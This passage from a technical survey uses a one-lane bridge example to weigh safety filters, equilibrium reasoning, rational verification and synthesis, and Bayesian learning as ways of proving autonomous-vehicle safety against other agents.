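Another approach keeps the worst-case analysis but uses it only as a last resort. According to *Safety with Agency* (2025), a safety filter checks the actions that another program proposes and changes an action only if it would compromise future safety. The program can therefore choose any action while the robot is well inside the safe set. This removes one source of excess caution. According to *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026), controllers taken directly from reachability analysis do not let the safety margin V fall, so they restrict the robot even when it is far from danger.

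The simplest filter does nothing until a violation is imminent and then takes over abruptly. *Safety with Agency* proposes a "human-centred" filter for drivers in AI-assisted motorsport. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) describes it as changing the proposed action only as much as safety requires, with a setting for how strongly it intervenes as the robot nears the edge of the safe set. Filters like these make the robot smoother and quicker inside the safe set, but they don't enlarge it. On the bridge, they would still block Go as long as B is there.

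Hu's approach does enlarge it, by letting the robot rule out some of the opponent's actions as it learns. In Hu's example, a car meets somebody crossing the road who may be a pedestrian, moving at up to 2 m/s along the road, or a Segway rider, moving at up to 8 m/s. The car updates its belief about which it is, and once the probability of a Segway falls below 20%, the filter stops allowing for a Segway's movements. The passive safety formula gives a sense of the gain. The robot in the earlier example needs 10.5 m if obstacles may move at 8 m/s, but only 3.6 m if they are limited to 2 m/s.

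The car is now safe only if its belief is right. In Hu's simulation, an adversary learned to move in ways that kept the belief near fifty-fifty, so the car was slow to recognise what it was facing. The beliefs also add variables to the state, so Hu has to approximate V with a neural network. Hu therefore aims for a guarantee that holds with high probability over a limited time, and concentrates the verification on situations where the car's inference is likely to be reliable.

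Hu builds on a statistical test by Lin and Bansal, which draws random starting states, simulates a run from each and counts the failures. If N runs produce no failure and (1 − ε)ᴺ is at most β, the probability of failure is at most ε with confidence 1 − β. (Here ε is a probability, not a reaction time.) For example, 688 runs without a failure give 99.9% confidence that at most 1% of starting states lead to one. Lowering that 1% to one in a billion would take about 6.9 billion runs. Such tests also cover only the simulated opponents, whereas the exact worst-case analysis covers all opponents.

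### How much payoff does caution cost?

Designers who cannot accept waiting forever may ask how much an agent has to give up for a worst-case guarantee. In *Competitive Safety Analysis*, Tennenholtz (2002) compares the payoff that a maximin strategy guarantees, whatever the other agents do, with the payoff in a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one for each agent, from which no agent gains by deviating alone. An equilibrium strategy may do badly if the other agents deviate from theirs.

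In some games, an agent's maximin strategy gives it the same expected payoff as an equilibrium. Suppose two agents each send a message down one of two lines. The fast line is worth 90 to an agent that uses it alone and the slow line 72, and sharing a line halves its value. Under the maximin strategy, an agent picks the fast line with probability 4/9 and expects exactly 60 whichever line the other agent uses. In the equilibrium where both agents randomise, each picks the fast line with probability 2/3 and also expects 60, but this strategy doesn't guarantee that expected payoff if the other agent deviates.

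Tennenholtz proves that, in some games with two players and two actions each, a player's maximin strategy guarantees the same expected payoff as an equilibrium. The result holds if neither player has tied payoffs or an action that is always worse than the other, and the maximin strategy gives both actions a positive probability. It can fail if the maximin strategy always picks the same action. In one of Tennenholtz's games, such a strategy guarantees 50, while the only equilibrium gives the player 52.

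The maximin payoff can be close to the equilibrium payoff even with many agents. When many agents share two lines and the slower line is more than half as fast as the other, a cautious agent can secure at least 8/9 of its equilibrium payoff. If the lines can have any speeds, it can secure at least 3/4. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid, the share is about 37%, or 1/e.

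In these games the others can do only limited damage, such as slowing down a message or winning an auction. A collision is far worse, and Tennenholtz's guarantees all concern average payoffs, so they would allow disasters that were rare enough.

The bridge example also shows that matching an equilibrium payoff may be a weak guarantee. A single round has three equilibria: A goes and B waits, B goes and A waits, or each goes with probability 1/101. A's expected payoff is 1 in the first and 0 in the other two. By always waiting, A guarantees itself 0, which matches its payoff in two of the three equilibria, but it may never cross the bridge.

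## Does it help to assume that everyone is perfectly rational?

Under the strongest version of this assumption, A has very little to guess. Everyone knows everyone's goals and takes the action that best serves their own goals, given what they expect. Everyone also knows that the others do this, knows that the others know it, and so on without end. Game theorists call this common knowledge of rationality.

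*As Soon as Possible but Rationally* (2024) argues that a detailed model of a human or a sophisticated robot may be hard to build, but that identifying their goals is often easier. This is a practical reason to start from goals. The argument seems fair at a bridge, since nearly every driver wants to reach the other side undamaged.

### What common knowledge rules out

The payoffs for one round are the same as before, except that a collision costs each car 99 instead of 100, which gives rounder numbers. A's payoff comes first:

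| | B waits | B goes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **A goes** | 1, 0 | −99, −99 |

*A general definition of perfect equilibrium* (2025) says that one strategy dominates another if it never gives the player a lower expected payoff, whatever the others do, and gives a higher one in at least one case. If it gives a higher payoff in every case, the dominance is strict. A rational player never uses a strictly dominated strategy, because no belief about the others could make it the best choice. For example, once A has left the bridge, B gets 0 by waiting and 1 by going, so a rational B goes.

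Deleting one player's dominated strategies can make some of another player's strategies dominated, so game theorists repeat the deletion until no dominated strategies remain. In a finite two-player game, the strategies left after repeatedly deleting strictly dominated ones are exactly the rationalisable ones, each of which is a best reply to some belief about a rational opponent.

While both cars are still at the bridge, no action can be deleted, because going is better for A if B waits, and waiting is better if B goes. A can justify going by expecting B to wait. B would wait if it expected A to go, and A would go if it expected B to wait, so the justification is circular and doesn't require either car to make a mistake. A can justify waiting in the same way, by expecting B to go because B expects A to wait.

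Both actions are therefore rationalisable for both cars, and common knowledge of rationality excludes neither a collision nor a standstill in that round.

### Three equilibria

A Nash equilibrium also requires the players' expectations to be correct, which leaves the three equilibria already seen: A goes and B waits, B goes and A waits, or both cars choose at random. If B goes with probability q, then A expects (1 − q) − 99q = 1 − 100q from going and 0 from waiting. A is willing to randomise only if these are equal, so q = 0.01. By the same calculation, A must also go with probability 0.01 for B to be willing to randomise.

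In this mixed equilibrium, a round ends in a collision with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 and in a standstill with probability 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801. Exactly one car crosses with probability 0.0198. If the cars repeat the same mix until at least one moves, they wait about 50 rounds on average, and 1 in 199 encounters ends in a collision (0.0001/(0.0001 + 0.0198)). Cars that are perfectly rational and have correct expectations can therefore still crash at a rate that no regulator would accept.

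The repetition is only an illustration, not an equilibrium analysis. In the repeated game, a car that waits can still cross later, so waiting is worth more than 0 and the cars would go less than 1% of the time.

The two orderly equilibria are safe, but the theory doesn't determine which one the cars will play. If A acts on the first equilibrium and B on the second, both go. *Noncooperative Coordination via a Trading-based Auction* (2025) calls this the equilibrium selection problem, in which the agents have to agree on one equilibrium to interact safely and efficiently.

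Choosing the best equilibrium doesn't solve the problem. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) mentions methods that compute equilibria with the highest social welfare, which usually means the highest total payoff. On the bridge, the two orderly equilibria tie because the payoffs add up to 1 in both. Choosing the equilibrium that is best for the worse-off car doesn't help either, because that car gets 0 in all three. Only the mixed equilibrium treats the cars alike, but it is the one with the crashes.

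The problem also occurs outside toy examples. In a case study in *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026), two vehicles meet in a constrained space. Each knows the other's destination, but they still need a method for choosing among the equilibria. The paper links this setting to recent news reports of autonomous vehicles deadlocking.

Meeting the same driver repeatedly can make matters worse. Hyland's (2026) Oxford doctoral thesis, *A Computational Perspective on Incentives in Multi-Agent Systems*, describes the folk theorem. If players repeat a game forever and care about their average payoff, every outcome that gives each player at least what they could guarantee alone arises in some Nash equilibrium. Suppose A and B meet at the bridge every morning, with any damage repaired overnight. Each can guarantee a payoff of 0 by waiting.

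- Both cars waiting every morning is an equilibrium outcome, since it gives each of them 0. If either ever goes, the other punishes it by going every morning from then on.
- Taking turns, but crashing on purpose every thousandth morning, is an equilibrium outcome too. It gives each car about 0.4 on average, and the same threat makes sure that both turn up for the crash.

So progress fails in some equilibria of this game and safety fails in others. Nobody expects drivers to behave like this, but assuming that they are perfectly rational doesn't rule it out.

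An authority can also remove unwanted equilibria by changing the payoffs. Suppose B has to pay a toll of 2 whenever it goes. Crossing alone is then worth −1 to B, so going is strictly dominated. B waits, and A goes because it knows B will wait. But B still has no reason to cross once A has left, so the toll would have to apply only while A is at the bridge.

Hyland likewise distinguishes between static taxes, which stay fixed throughout the game, and dynamic taxes, which depend on what has happened so far. Hyland studies how hard it is to decide whether there is a tax scheme that makes a property hold in some or all equilibria. The agents put their goals before costs, so taxes can only steer them between outcomes that serve those goals equally well.

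### If our car visibly goes first

Assuming perfect rationality helps much more if the cars don't choose at the same moment. Suppose A can drive onto the bridge before B decides, and B can see that A has no way back. If it does, B gets −99 from going and 0 from waiting, so it waits. Once A has crossed and left, B gets 1 from going and 0 from waiting, so it crosses too, and there is no collision.

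This short argument uses all of the following premises:

1. B sees that A has committed itself before B makes its own choice.
2. A cannot back out, and B knows this.
3. B has not already committed itself to going.
4. B understands that the cars will collide if it goes too.
5. B prefers waiting to colliding, and prefers crossing an empty bridge to staying where it is.
6. B takes its best action, both when it sees A on the bridge and after A has left.
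7. Both cars physically do what their drivers choose.

Common knowledge of rationality is not required. B can see what A has done, so it doesn't need to assume anything about how A reasons. The exact payoffs don't matter either, only their order.

The sixth premise is stronger than assuming that the two cars play a Nash equilibrium. Suppose B's strategy is to go no matter what A does. A's best reply is to wait, and going is then B's best reply to A, so this is a Nash equilibrium even though A moves first. But this equilibrium depends on a threat that B would have no reason to carry out if A drove onto the bridge. A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such threats by requiring that the strategies still form a Nash equilibrium after any possible history (Brice, 2026, *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*).

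*Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) makes a similar distinction for driving. It recommends leader-follower models when agents commit in a clear order, and Nash equilibria when they respond to each other, as in merging or at a roundabout. It warns that Nash equilibria depend on strong assumptions about rationality and are hard to find when cars have many continuous options.

Committing first is dangerous if a premise fails. If B goes anyway with probability q, A's expected payoff is 1 − 100q, so committing is worse than waiting when q is above 1%. Two cars that commit at the same moment will collide, since neither can back out.

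*Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (2025) gives a similar example with an autonomous vehicle and a family waiting to cross the street. In the equilibrium with the highest payoff for the vehicle, it keeps its speed and the family waits. If the family crosses anyway, the payoffs fall to −50 for the vehicle and −100 for the family. A third, more cautious action by the vehicle would make both sides much less vulnerable to such surprises for a small loss in payoff, but it isn't part of any Nash equilibrium. The paper therefore proposes a different solution concept that allows for some deviation by the other players.

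### Checking a property in every equilibrium

Computer scientists have built the rationality assumption into an approach called rational verification. Every agent has a goal, usually a formula of linear temporal logic (LTL), the logic that uses □ and ◇. Rational verification checks whether a property φ holds when the agents' strategies form an equilibrium.

*On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2022) defines the basic problem, E-Nash, as deciding whether a given game has a Nash equilibrium whose run satisfies a given formula φ. To find out whether φ holds in every equilibrium, one checks whether any equilibrium satisfies ¬φ; if none does, φ holds in all of them. The program EVE, described in *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (2020), can check both versions and construct the equilibrium strategies.

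Suppose each car's only goal on the bridge is to cross eventually, and both use deterministic strategies. All three of our properties then hold in every equilibrium:

- If both cars first go in the same round, they collide and neither crosses. Either could have waited for that round and crossed afterwards, so this isn't an equilibrium.
- If neither car ever goes first, either could reach its goal by going, so this isn't an equilibrium either.
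- In every equilibrium, then, one car goes before the other. The second car crosses afterwards, because otherwise it would be missing a goal within its reach.

A can still crash despite this theorem. "Go in round one" is A's part of one equilibrium and B's part of another, and if both cars go then, they collide. The theorem covers pairs of strategies that form an equilibrium, but the engineers choose only one of the two strategies.

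The check also takes a lot of computation. Ordinary verification of an LTL formula needs memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. With LTL goals and an LTL property, rational verification is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the time needed can grow roughly like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ for a problem of size n. That is about 4 billion steps for n = 5 and 18 billion billion for n = 6.

Gutierrez and colleagues show that verifying a system whose agents are assumed to be perfectly rational takes less computation when the goals are simpler. Some of their results use GR(1), a restricted form of linear temporal logic (LTL) for statements of the kind "if these things happen again and again, then those things happen again and again".

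| Agents' goals | Property to check | Difficulty of E-Nash |
|---|---|---|
| LTL | LTL | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| GR(1) | LTL | PSPACE-complete (polynomial memory) |
| GR(1) | GR(1) | Polynomial time if the number of agents is fixed |
| Average payoff | LTL | PSPACE-complete |
| Average payoff | GR(1) | NP-complete |

The bridge is one of the easy cases. A car that has crossed stays across, so "eventually across" means the same as "across again and again", which GR(1) can express. But these results assume that every agent sees the whole state of the game, which drivers rarely do. With imperfect information, the problem is undecidable in general, meaning that no program can solve every case.

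### Building a module for rational neighbours

Rational synthesis constructs the module's strategy instead of checking an existing system. Fisman, Kupferman and Lustig (2009), in *Rational Synthesis*, introduced the problem. The input is a goal φ₀ for the system and goals φ₁, …, φₙ for the other agents. The output is a strategy for everyone, π₀, π₁, …, πₙ, such that

1. the run that these strategies produce together satisfies φ₀;
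2. once the system is following π₀, the strategies π₁, …, πₙ form an equilibrium among the other agents.

In their example, two computers share files. Each wants to download again and again, which it can do only while the other uploads, and neither has any reason of its own to upload. The first computer has no strategy that guarantees its goal whatever its partner does. But suppose it announces that it will upload in the first step and then always copy its partner's previous action. The partner can now keep downloading only if it keeps uploading, so by pursuing its own goal it also serves the first computer's.

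The definition requires only that one suitable equilibrium exists. *Strategy Logic with Imperfect Information* (2020) calls this the cooperative version, because the designer may tell the other agents which equilibrium to play. Fisman and colleagues think this can be reasonable when an authority publishes a technical standard, since a programmer who follows the standard expects others to follow it too. They concede that nothing is guaranteed if another player deviates from a Nash equilibrium. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* adds that the guarantee can fail even if the others' new behaviour still meets their own specifications.

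In the non-cooperative version, the other agents may play any equilibrium. If R(σ) is the set of rational responses to the module's strategy σ, the guarantee becomes

∃σ ∀τ ∈ R(σ) : the run of σ against τ satisfies φ.

R(σ) depends on the module's own strategy, unlike the Ω we have used so far. The others are supposed to respond to what the module will do, so they have to know its strategy. On the bridge, B sees A's choice only after making its own, so B would need to know A's program in advance.

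If B does know it, at least two modules satisfy all three properties on the bridge. One goes in round one, and B's rational response is to let it pass and then cross. The other waits until B has left and then goes, and any rational response by B includes crossing at some point.

Both modules solve the synthesis problem, but the second is much better. If B is confused or doesn't know about A's program, the first module may crash, while the second can at worst wait forever. A designer can aim for a module like the second by requiring safety against every physically possible strategy and assuming rationality only to prove progress.

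Fisman and colleagues proved that their version of rational synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete, whether the solution is a Nash equilibrium, a subgame-perfect equilibrium or a set of dominant strategies (strategies that are best whatever the others do). Ordinary LTL synthesis against a hostile environment is already 2EXPTIME-complete, so assuming rationality does not move the problem into a harder complexity class.

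Rational synthesis is harder for other kinds of goals. Brice shows that it is undecidable in energy games, in which an agent has to keep a stock such as battery charge from running out. Nobody knows whether it is decidable when agents care about average payoffs and the environment contains any number of agents.

*Rational verification and checking for Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria in graph games* (2023) recommends checking a finished controller by testing its fixed strategy against every rational response. Brice also studies this test, which has a loophole that Brice calls "the temptation of chaos". In some games with average payoffs, no subgame-perfect equilibrium exists. If a module pushes the others into such a situation, they have no rational responses, so the module passes the test however badly it behaves. Ω is empty again, but here the module itself may have caused this.

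Brice closes the loophole by testing the module against responses that are as rational as possible. In these responses, no agent can gain more than ε by deviating after any history, where ε is as small as the game allows. For average payoffs, this test is Pᴺᴾ-complete, so a polynomial-time program could carry it out if it could look up the answers to NP problems as it ran.

### Assuming only that others avoid dominated strategies

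In *Assume-Admissible Synthesis*, Brenguier, Raskin and Sankur (2015) make a weaker assumption that does not involve equilibria. They assume only that every agent uses an admissible strategy, meaning one that no other strategy dominates. For an agent with a yes-or-no goal, strategy σ′ dominates σ if it reaches the goal against every opponent that σ succeeds against and at least one more. The module then needs an admissible strategy that reaches its goal against every combination of the others' admissible strategies.

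Brenguier and colleagues compare this rule with earlier ones using the example of a scheduler that handles requests from a software device driver. The scheduler must serve requests for one task within three rounds and requests for another after exactly three rounds, and must never run both tasks at once. The driver must keep making both kinds of request, but must not repeat one until the scheduler has granted it. Neither side can guarantee its goal alone, since the scheduler could ignore every request and the driver could make requests constantly.

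Cooperative rational synthesis accepts a solution in which the scheduler and the device driver follow one exact sequence of requests and grants. If either departs from it even once, each switches to making the other fail. These threats make the solution an equilibrium, but nobody would want an operating system that worked this way. The assume-admissible rule instead gives the scheduler a strategy that works with every driver that waits for each grant and always eventually makes another request.

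Brenguier and colleagues prove that any combination of the two sides' suitable strategies works, so the sides don't have to agree on which ones to use. They call this property rectangularity. If some agents switch to other admissible strategies, the remaining agents still reach their goals. Rational synthesis with Nash or subgame-perfect equilibria lacks this property. *Non-Zero Sum Games for Reactive Synthesis* (2015) concludes that the players only need to agree on the assumption that everyone's strategy is admissible.

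The rule also takes less computation to apply. The problem is PSPACE-complete for a broad class of goals, and solvable in polynomial time when every goal is to visit certain states again and again. Brenguier and colleagues consider games in which players take turns. *Admissibility in Concurrent Games* (2017) extends the method to games in which players move at the same time, as on the bridge.

On the bridge itself, however, the rule has no solution for A. Suppose again that each car wants to cross eventually and uses a deterministic strategy. If B first goes in round n and otherwise crosses after A, it fails only against an A that also first goes in round n. If B waits until A has left and then crosses, it fails only against an A that never goes first. Each of these strategies succeeds in cases where the others fail, so all of them are admissible, and whatever A does, one of them stops A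 from crossing.

Repeating the elimination doesn't help, because the same strategies survive every time. Admissibility excludes only drivers who might never cross even after A has left the bridge empty.

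## Can the module learn to predict agents that reason without limit?

A cannot work out whether B will go or wait just from knowing that B is rational, but A can also watch what B does. If a module could learn to predict every driver it met, engineers would not have to assume anything about how drivers reason.

### The opponent that does the opposite

Suppose A uses a predictor, a deterministic program that always finishes, to read everything that has happened so far and forecast whether B's next action will be Go or Wait. Then a driver B can make the forecast wrong in every round by running a copy of the predictor on the same history and doing the opposite of its forecast. This B is an ordinary program too, since it consists of A's predictor and one extra instruction. Logicians call this kind of proof a diagonal argument.

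On the bridge, A goes when it expects B to wait and waits when it expects B to go. A never gets across, whichever action the predictor forecasts for B. If it forecasts Wait, B goes and the cars collide. If it forecasts Go, both cars wait.

Giving B's source code to the predictor would not help. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) points out that simulation fails when programs A and B each depend on the other's output, because A then simulates B simulating A without end. A perfect prediction procedure would also allow a version of the liar's paradox, in which a program returns 0 if the procedure predicts that it will return 1, and returns 1 otherwise.

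Forecasting a probability doesn't help either if B can also compute that probability. B goes whenever the forecast probability of Go is below one half and waits otherwise, so the forecast is off by at least one half in every round.

Randomness that B cannot see helps the predictor. If the predictor tosses a fair coin to choose its forecast, it is right half the time whatever B does. No predictor can do better against a B that knows its program, since B can always pick the action that the predictor is less likely to forecast. But if B goes, an A that acts on the coin-toss forecast crashes with probability one half. If A instead goes with a tiny probability p, as in the earlier worst-case strategy, the risk is at most p and A needs no forecast.

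The diagonal driver has to know A's program, see the same history and finish running the predictor before the round ends. If A's computer is much faster than B's, B can't do this in time. (In a single encounter B may not need to compute anything, since it can hit A simply by happening to go in the same round.)

A faster computer solves the problem for only one of the two cars. A Bayesian agent holds probabilities over possible strategies and updates them as it observes. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, note that such an agent usually needs to be more powerful than its environment. If B also tries to predict A, each car would have to be more powerful than the other.

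### The grain of truth

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, found a condition under which rational players do learn to predict each other. Their players repeat the same game forever. Each player

- knows its own payoffs, though not necessarily anyone else's;
- sees what everybody did after each round;
- starts with beliefs about the others' strategies and updates them by Bayes' rule;
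- maximises its expected payoff, with later rounds counting for less than earlier ones.

Let μ be the true probability distribution over infinite runs, given the strategies that the players actually use, and let μ_A be the distribution that A expects. The condition, which Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, state as absolute continuity, is that

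μ(E) > 0 implies μ_A(E) > 0, for every set of runs E.

Neither A's beliefs nor B's may rule out anything that can really happen. A simple way to satisfy this condition is to give the other players' true strategies some positive weight w, however small, called the "grain of truth".

If the condition holds, the players' forecasts become accurate with probability 1. For every ε > 0, there is also a round after which play closely resembles play in an ε-equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain more than ε by deviating alone.

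A small weight is enough because it limits the number of surprises. Suppose A and B meet at the bridge every morning, as in the folk theorem example. B's strategy is deterministic, and A gives it a weight of one in a billion. A therefore gives the actual history a probability of at least one in a billion, however long it becomes. Whenever B does something that A thought had at most a 1% chance, this probability shrinks by a factor of at least 100. That can happen at most four times, because a fifth would push the probability below one in a billion.

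If a collision has a payoff of −99 and A cares only about today's crossing, A goes only when it thinks B has at most a 1% chance of going. A can therefore hit B at most four times.

A safety proof cannot allow even four collisions, and the argument does not limit when they happen. B may wait for 9,999 mornings and cross on the next. Reaching an equilibrium does not make the bridge safe either, since the folk theorem allows patient players an equilibrium with a deliberate crash every thousandth morning. Finally, players learn to predict only what happens in the play they see. If A has waited every morning, it may have perfect forecasts and still not know whether B would have stopped for it.

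The condition is also hard to meet when both players choose optimally. Leike and colleagues show that it can hold in a small example based on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player believes that the other will cooperate until some fixed round or until somebody defects, and defect from then on. The best reply to any such belief is another strategy of the same form, so each player's beliefs cover what the other will do. If the players also consider tit for tat possible, which copies the other player's last action, the best reply may no longer be among the strategies they consider.

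### Why rich beliefs conflict with optimal play

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, describe a natural set of beliefs that fails to predict rational players. Two players repeat a game in which one wants their choices to match and the other wants them to differ. Each believes that the other tosses a biased coin every round, and tries to learn the bias. But for almost any estimate of the bias, one action is better than the other, so a rational player chooses it with certainty. Since neither player is tossing a coin, neither player's beliefs include what the other is doing.

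Nachbar (2005), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, shows that this difficulty is general. Let the anticipated strategies be those that a player's beliefs allow for. In a large class of repeated games, no beliefs satisfy all of the following:

1. Players learn to forecast play whenever everyone uses an anticipated strategy.
2. The sets of anticipated strategies are rich enough to include simple variations on their members.
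3. Each player has a best response, given its beliefs, that the other player anticipates.

The proof is another diagonal argument. Suppose a second lane opens on the bridge, and B wants to block A. Each morning both cars pick a lane, and A gets through only if they pick different ones. Let s be A's best strategy given its beliefs, and suppose s is deterministic and B anticipates it. B could use s to work out which lane A is about to take, and drive into it. This strategy is a simple variation on s, so by the second condition A anticipates it. By the first condition, A would learn to forecast B's lane if B played this way. A would then do better by switching lanes, so s was not A's best strategy.

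If s uses randomness, the argument also needs a premise that Wyeth and colleagues call purity. For every randomised strategy in the set, the set must contain a deterministic strategy that only takes actions the randomised one chooses with at least some fixed minimum probability.

The theorem also requires a game in which no action is at least as good as the others in every case, and in which knowing the opponent's action in advance raises the payoff a player can guarantee. On the two-lane bridge, a fixed lane guarantees A nothing, but A would always get through if it knew B's lane. On the one-lane bridge, A can guarantee a payoff of 0 by waiting, and 0 is still the best it can get if it knows that B will go. The theorem in this form therefore does not apply to the one-lane bridge, where two ordinary drivers may well learn that one of them always goes first.

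### Rational players who cannot predict each other

Nachbar's theorem is about what players believe. Foster and Young allow any beliefs and any way of learning from observed actions, and derive their impossibility result from uncertainty about payoffs.

They start with a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss and both players give every action some probability in every equilibrium. The two-lane contest is such a game if we score being blocked as a loss for A and a gain for B. Before play starts, each payoff shifts by a small random amount drawn from a continuous range. Each player learns only its own payoffs, and the two then play the changed game forever. If the random amounts are small enough, then for almost every draw it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict the other and that play never settles near an equilibrium. "Learning to predict" here requires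 only that the average squared error of the forecasts go to zero, so occasional bad forecasts are allowed.

For players who care only about the current round, the proof is short:

1. In the two-lane contest, both players' forecasts cannot be right if both choose a lane for certain, because the one who loses would have switched. At least one of them must randomise.
2. A perfectly rational player randomises only if both lanes have exactly the same expected payoff.
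3. After any given history, the player makes one particular forecast, so this equality is a single equation in its payoffs. There are only countably many finite histories, and randomly drawn real numbers satisfy any of these equations with probability zero.

Patient players are harder to analyse, because they might accept a worse lane today to influence the other player tomorrow. Foster and Young show that if both players learned to predict, there would be arbitrarily long stretches in which almost all their forecasts were nearly right. Neither player can expect to win much in such a stretch, since each can roughly break even by tossing a fair coin. Both must therefore keep randomising, because either could win a lot against a predictable opponent. But a player that randomises throughout a long stretch must be indifferent between taking the left lane every time and taking the right lane every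 time. Foster and Young vary one number in the player's payoffs and show that at most one value produces this indifference, so the probability is again zero.

The second step depends on perfect rationality, so the argument would not apply to a driver that tossed a coin whenever two options were nearly equal. Foster and Young extend the result to every finite game if the random amounts are normally distributed, but then it holds only with positive probability. This is because normal noise always has some chance, perhaps a tiny one, of turning a game like the one-lane bridge into a contest.

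Traffic statistics can look orderly even when individual choices can't be predicted. In contests of this kind, if each player chooses its best reply to the other's past frequencies, the long-run frequencies approach the equilibrium. An engineer may then correctly report that B takes the left lane half the time, but this doesn't help A predict which lane B will take on a given morning.

### Optimal play may not be computable

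John Nachbar and William Zame proved in 1996 that in many repeated games with discounting, including the prisoner's dilemma, at least one computable strategy has no computable best response, so no program can optimise perfectly against it.

To see why, suppose B treats A's moves in certain rounds as answers to questions of the form "Will program n output 0 or 1?" B then runs program n, one step per round, and punishes A if the program stops with the other output. If the program never stops, B punishes neither answer. B is computable because it only has to run one more step each time.

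A best response would always give an answer that avoids punishment. But for any computable strategy A uses, there is a program n that computes A's answer to question n and outputs the opposite. A will be punished for that answer and would have done better with the other one.

The theorem concerns exact best responses. Because later rounds count for less, a program can get within any ε of the best payoff by simulating a computable B far enough ahead. Still, a proof that assumes perfectly rational drivers may apply to drivers that no computer could implement. The set of all computable strategies also does not contain a best response to every one of its members, so it cannot provide a grain of truth for perfectly rational players.

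### Reflective oracles

*Reflective Oracles* introduced a way round the diagonal argument. An oracle, in the theory of computation, is a black box that a program can consult. This one answers questions of the form "Does program T, given input x, output 1 with probability greater than p?", even if T itself consults the oracle. It must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random. (If T might run forever, the oracle also has some freedom in how it treats the missing output.)

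Suppose B asks the oracle whether B will go with probability greater than one half, then does the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answered yes, B would never go, and the answer would be wrong. If it always answered no, B would always go, and the answer would again be wrong. The oracle is consistent only if it answers yes with probability one half. B then goes with probability exactly one half, for which either answer is allowed. A could not forecast B's choice before, but it now knows the odds and therefore waits.

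Leike and colleagues use this to build a large set of strategies that satisfies the grain-of-truth condition. The set consists of every strategy a program can carry out with random numbers and access to one fixed reflective oracle. It includes every computable strategy and a best response to any suitable mixture of its members, because a program can ask the oracle which of two actions has the higher expected payoff. If the payoffs are equal, the oracle may choose at random.

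These random choices are also why the impossibility theorems do not apply. The set violates purity because some of its randomised strategies have no deterministic counterpart in it. Foster and Young's argument fails here because the set is countable, so it cannot accommodate payoffs with arbitrary real-valued noise, and because the oracle can make two expected payoffs exactly equal.

Wyeth and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, say the 2016 paper did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They solve it by constructing a mixture that is itself in the set and gives every other member at least some fixed fraction of its probability. Players that expect this mixture from their opponents have a grain of truth, and their best responses are also in the set. In a known repeated game, their play therefore approaches an equilibrium in Kalai and Lehrer's sense.

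Bayesian players can fail to converge if they also have to learn what game they are in. In an example by Leike and colleagues, two players repeat a matching game, and each believes that departing from its current routine would probably bring it zero reward forever. One player cycles through the same three moves, while the other always makes the same move and loses two rounds out of three. Because of its belief, the losing player never tries another move, so it never learns that it could do better.

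Thompson sampling avoids this problem. The agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again. In any computable game, even one whose players do not know that the others exist, the probability that each Thompson sampler is within ε of its best response tends to 1. On the road, however, the agent may draw the hypothesis that B always waits and drive onto the bridge because of it.

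No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly. Leike and colleagues show that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning a program can produce guesses that converge to the oracle's answers. Their program keeps a growing table of rounded answers, checks them by running each machine for a limited number of steps, and backtracks when the table becomes inconsistent. Every answer eventually settles, but the program cannot detect when. The strategies built on the oracle are also limit-computable, so a car that must decide in a tenth of a second has only the current guess, with no bound on its error. Even with a perfect oracle, play would converge to equilibrium only in the limit of infinitely many rounds.

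Both cars must also use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify for human agents, although they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or partly cooperative systems. On the bridge, one reflective oracle fits the equilibrium in which A goes and B waits, and another fits the reverse. A shared oracle therefore determines in advance who goes first, which A was supposed to learn by watching B.

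### Safety from the first round

A theorem about the limit allows any behaviour in the first million rounds, but a single collision in those rounds refutes a safety claim. The convergence theorem for Thompson sampling is even less reassuring if the first collision destroys the car for good, because the theorem compares the agent's strategy with the best one still available after what has already happened. Once the car is destroyed, all strategies do equally well, so anything the car does from then on counts as a best response.

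Learning can protect A from the first round onward if A initially gives enough weight to B's true strategy. In the daily bridge example, suppose B is deterministic and A cares only about today's crossing. If A's initial weight on B's true strategy is above 1%, A never hits B. B's moves always match that strategy, so the weight never falls. Whenever B is about to go, A therefore gives this a probability above 1% and waits.

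At most 99 strategies can each have a weight above 1%, so this guarantee covers a list of no more than 99 kinds of driver. If we raise the penalty for a collision to 999,999, A becomes more cautious and the list can contain up to 999,999 strategies. But somebody still has to write the list before A meets B, and a driver who is not on it may hit A. This list is the environment assumption Ω, which observation was supposed to replace.

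Learning can help more with progress than with safety. A safety filter can block dangerous actions regardless of the forecasts, so that the module uses forecasts only to choose among the remaining actions. For example, while A is still far enough from the bridge to stop, it can drive closer and see whether B slows down. If the forecast is wrong, A loses some time. Once A has to drive onto the bridge to find out what B will do, it can no longer test its forecast safely.

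## What can be proved if the others' reasoning is limited?

One way to write such a list of possible drivers is to start from a theory of how agents choose when their reasoning is limited in depth, accuracy, memory or computing power.

### Drivers who think a few steps ahead

The drivers in the earlier table use level-k reasoning, in which each driver expects an opponent to reason exactly one level below them. *CHARMS* (2025), a level-k driving model, justifies this assumption by arguing that people overestimate their own reasoning.

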